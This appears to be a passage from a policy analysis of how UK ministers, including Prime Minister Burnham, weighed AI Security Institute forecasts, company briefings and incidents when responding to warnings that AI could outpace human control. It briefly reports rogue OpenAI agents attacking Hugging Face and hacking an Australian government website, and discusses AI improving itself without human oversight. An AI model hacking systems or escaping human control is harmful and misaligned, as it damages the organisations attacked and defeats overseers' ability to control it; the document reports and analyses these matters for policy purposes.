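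Self's *Burnham* (2026) reports that AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, and its director of research, Nate Burnikell, wrote the letter, and that Burnham asked them to publish it. They told him that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that this seemed to be speeding up development. They also warned that clear evidence of a sharp acceleration might appear only once it was under way. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), they thought AI improving itself without human involvement had "come a lot closer in recent months".

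Burnham deserves some credit for keeping "highly uncertain", a qualification politicians often drop. But he went further than the passages he quoted from the letter, telling MPs both that the world was "approaching a dangerous tipping point" and that "we're at the tipping point". A tipping point suggests that events will soon be hard to reverse, but AISI's directors had written only that AI "could" outpace control on the current course, without giving a date or using a Yardstick phrase.

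Three years earlier, Sunak had told the public not to lose sleep over losing control of AI. Burnham said it would be the main subject of Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. He hoped to agree a "Manchester Compact" at the leaders' summit that November, based on human control, openness about risks, independent checks, and the use of AI for good. He also announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* (2026) adds that AISI was expected to propose international technical standards, which would give it a direct role in the negotiations.

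AISI's letter clearly influenced what Burnham said. It is less certain that the letter led to the committee or the compact, because he had other reasons to act that week. He had spoken to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind two days earlier, and his office said he had pressed them on what they were seeing in their research. Amodei had also published an essay that month proposing principles for AI legislation, including independent evaluators, which resemble Burnham's independent checks. But Burnham can't simply have copied the essay, because Amodei also wanted measures to manage the pace of development, which none of Burnham's four principles covers.

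Burnham was also dealing with a cyber attack that had forced the Department for Work and Pensions to take services offline. He said AI tools had enabled the attack, and told MPs that the NCSC had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. The attack is a better explanation than AISI's letter for the practical measures he announced, such as an urgent review of cyber defences across government. A forecast may have made ministers more willing to believe that AI was involved, but they would have had to respond to the attack anyway.

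### Still no frontier AI bill

Any growing belief among ministers that AI might escape control had not led to legislation by September 2025, when City AM found neither a bill nor a consultation. Westminster Brief's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* reports that in June a minister had told the Lords that the government was still committed to AI legislation and hoped to begin a public consultation before the end of the year. In January 2026 Baroness Ritchie asked about the promise to consult and legislate on AGI and superintelligence, which she said experts warned could lead to human extinction (Parallel Parliament, *Thursday 22nd January 2026*, 2026).

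The measures Burnham announced in November did not include a frontier AI bill. The government instead said it would amend the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already before Parliament when Kendall and Jarvis wrote their letter. The amendment was modest and would only commit ministers to review whether the bill's new rules should cover government services. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, had earlier said the government would explore strengthening parts of the bill to protect hospitals and utilities.

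The government also took longer over its cyber plan than seemed wise given its own figures on AI progress. In an April letter, Kendall and Jarvis promised to publish a National Cyber Action Plan "shortly". In November the government gave a date of 9 December, nearly eight months after the letter. If the length of task that AI could complete doubled every four months, it would almost quadruple in that time.

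A more alarming estimate of how fast AI was improving was not enough to produce legislation, at least over the year in which AISI's figure for the doubling time fell from eight months to 4.7. Ministers may still have believed AISI but thought that a British law would achieve little against American and Chinese companies, or that it would drive away investment. Burnham's preference for an international agreement fits the first explanation.

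After OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, a parliamentary committee asked in a letter published by UK Parliament whether the government still thought voluntary commitments from AI companies were sufficient. The committee also raised concerns about Clifford's appointment to a global lobbying role.

### Who else was telling ministers that AI was moving fast?

The record contains as much evidence that companies influenced ministers as that official forecasters did. Sunak discussed existential risk with three chief executives before he received his scientists' paper, and later cited developers' warnings as a reason to act. Kyle relied on conversations with developers to explain how little anyone could foresee, and Burnham called two of them before he appeared in Parliament. A chief executive can ring the Prime Minister and describe an unreleased model, whereas an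 analyst's assessment has to pass through several layers of officials.

Company staff have also influenced the debate without speaking to ministers. In 2026 Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, said there was a more than 10% chance that AI could threaten human survival within ten years. British officials had published no forecast on the subject with both a number and a deadline. Burnham faced questions about the dangers of AI in the Commons soon afterwards, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. Hubinger meant his forecast as a warning, but a chance just above 10% is "highly unlikely" on the Yardstick, so a minister who read it in the official wording could have been reassured.

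Incidents have sometimes been more persuasive than forecasts. In LBC's *AI breach of UK cyber defences ‘likely, if not inevitable’, minister warns*, Narayan supports his prediction by pointing to a rogue OpenAI agent that had hacked an Australian government website. He could have quoted the NCSC's published judgements on AI and cyber attacks, but an attack on an ally's government is easier to explain at a press conference. His phrase "likely, if not inevitable" covers everything from 55% to certainty on the Yardstick.

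These routes are hard to separate because the same information travels along several of them. AISI's directors based part of their November letter on what was happening inside AI companies, and Burnham then asked the heads of two of those companies what they were seeing. A minister who hears the same account from an official, an adviser and an executive may feel that three people have confirmed it. Suppose a prime minister thinks there is a 20% chance that AI will soon improve itself without human help, and that a report from AISI should double the odds. His estimate should rise to 33%. If a chief executive then gives him equally strong independent evidence, it should rise to 50%, but if the executive describes experiments that AISI had already taken into account, it should stay at 33%.

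Companies can also affect official judgements by controlling access to their models. City AM noted in 2025 that AISI had no statutory powers. According to AJ Bell, the Financial Times reported in 2026 that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from AISI. That year the White House also temporarily barred Britain from the newest American models. LBC reported that it lifted the ban after Narayan lobbied against it. If AISI can't test the best models, it will probably underestimate how fast they are improving, and ministers will depend more on what the companies tell them.

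There is less evidence that GO-Science's scenarios changed what ministers said or did. The best-documented use of the 2026 set is the health department's exercise. Officials carried it out, and GO-Science described it without naming any decision that it changed. GO-Science wrote the scenarios for policy teams, so their influence is more likely to appear in internal plans than in ministers' speeches.

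### What unpublished advice could change

Outsiders know what AISI told Burnham in November only because he asked it to publish the letter, and he had a reason to ask because the letter supported what he was about to propose. A prime minister would be less likely to release a judgement from AISI or the Joint Intelligence Organisation that made his policy look foolish. The published record therefore probably overstates how often ministers agreed with their forecasters.

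It could also understate their influence. A draft of GO-Science's paper might have reached Downing Street in the summer of 2023, before Sunak decided to hold the summit. If the official advice on that decision quoted the draft, GO-Science would deserve some of the credit now given to Clifford and the companies. AISI's briefing for the April 2026 letter would show where the four-month figure came from. If the briefing gave that figure for cyber tasks, the ministers quoted it correctly, and AISI has not yet published the estimate behind it.

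The papers on the delayed AI bill might be the most revealing, because the public record fits three explanations for the delay. Officials may have told ministers that dangerous systems were unlikely before the next election, in which case a low estimate of the risk contributed to the delay. They may instead have advised that the risk was high and urgent, and ministers may have put growth or relations with Washington first. Or officials may never have estimated the likelihood.
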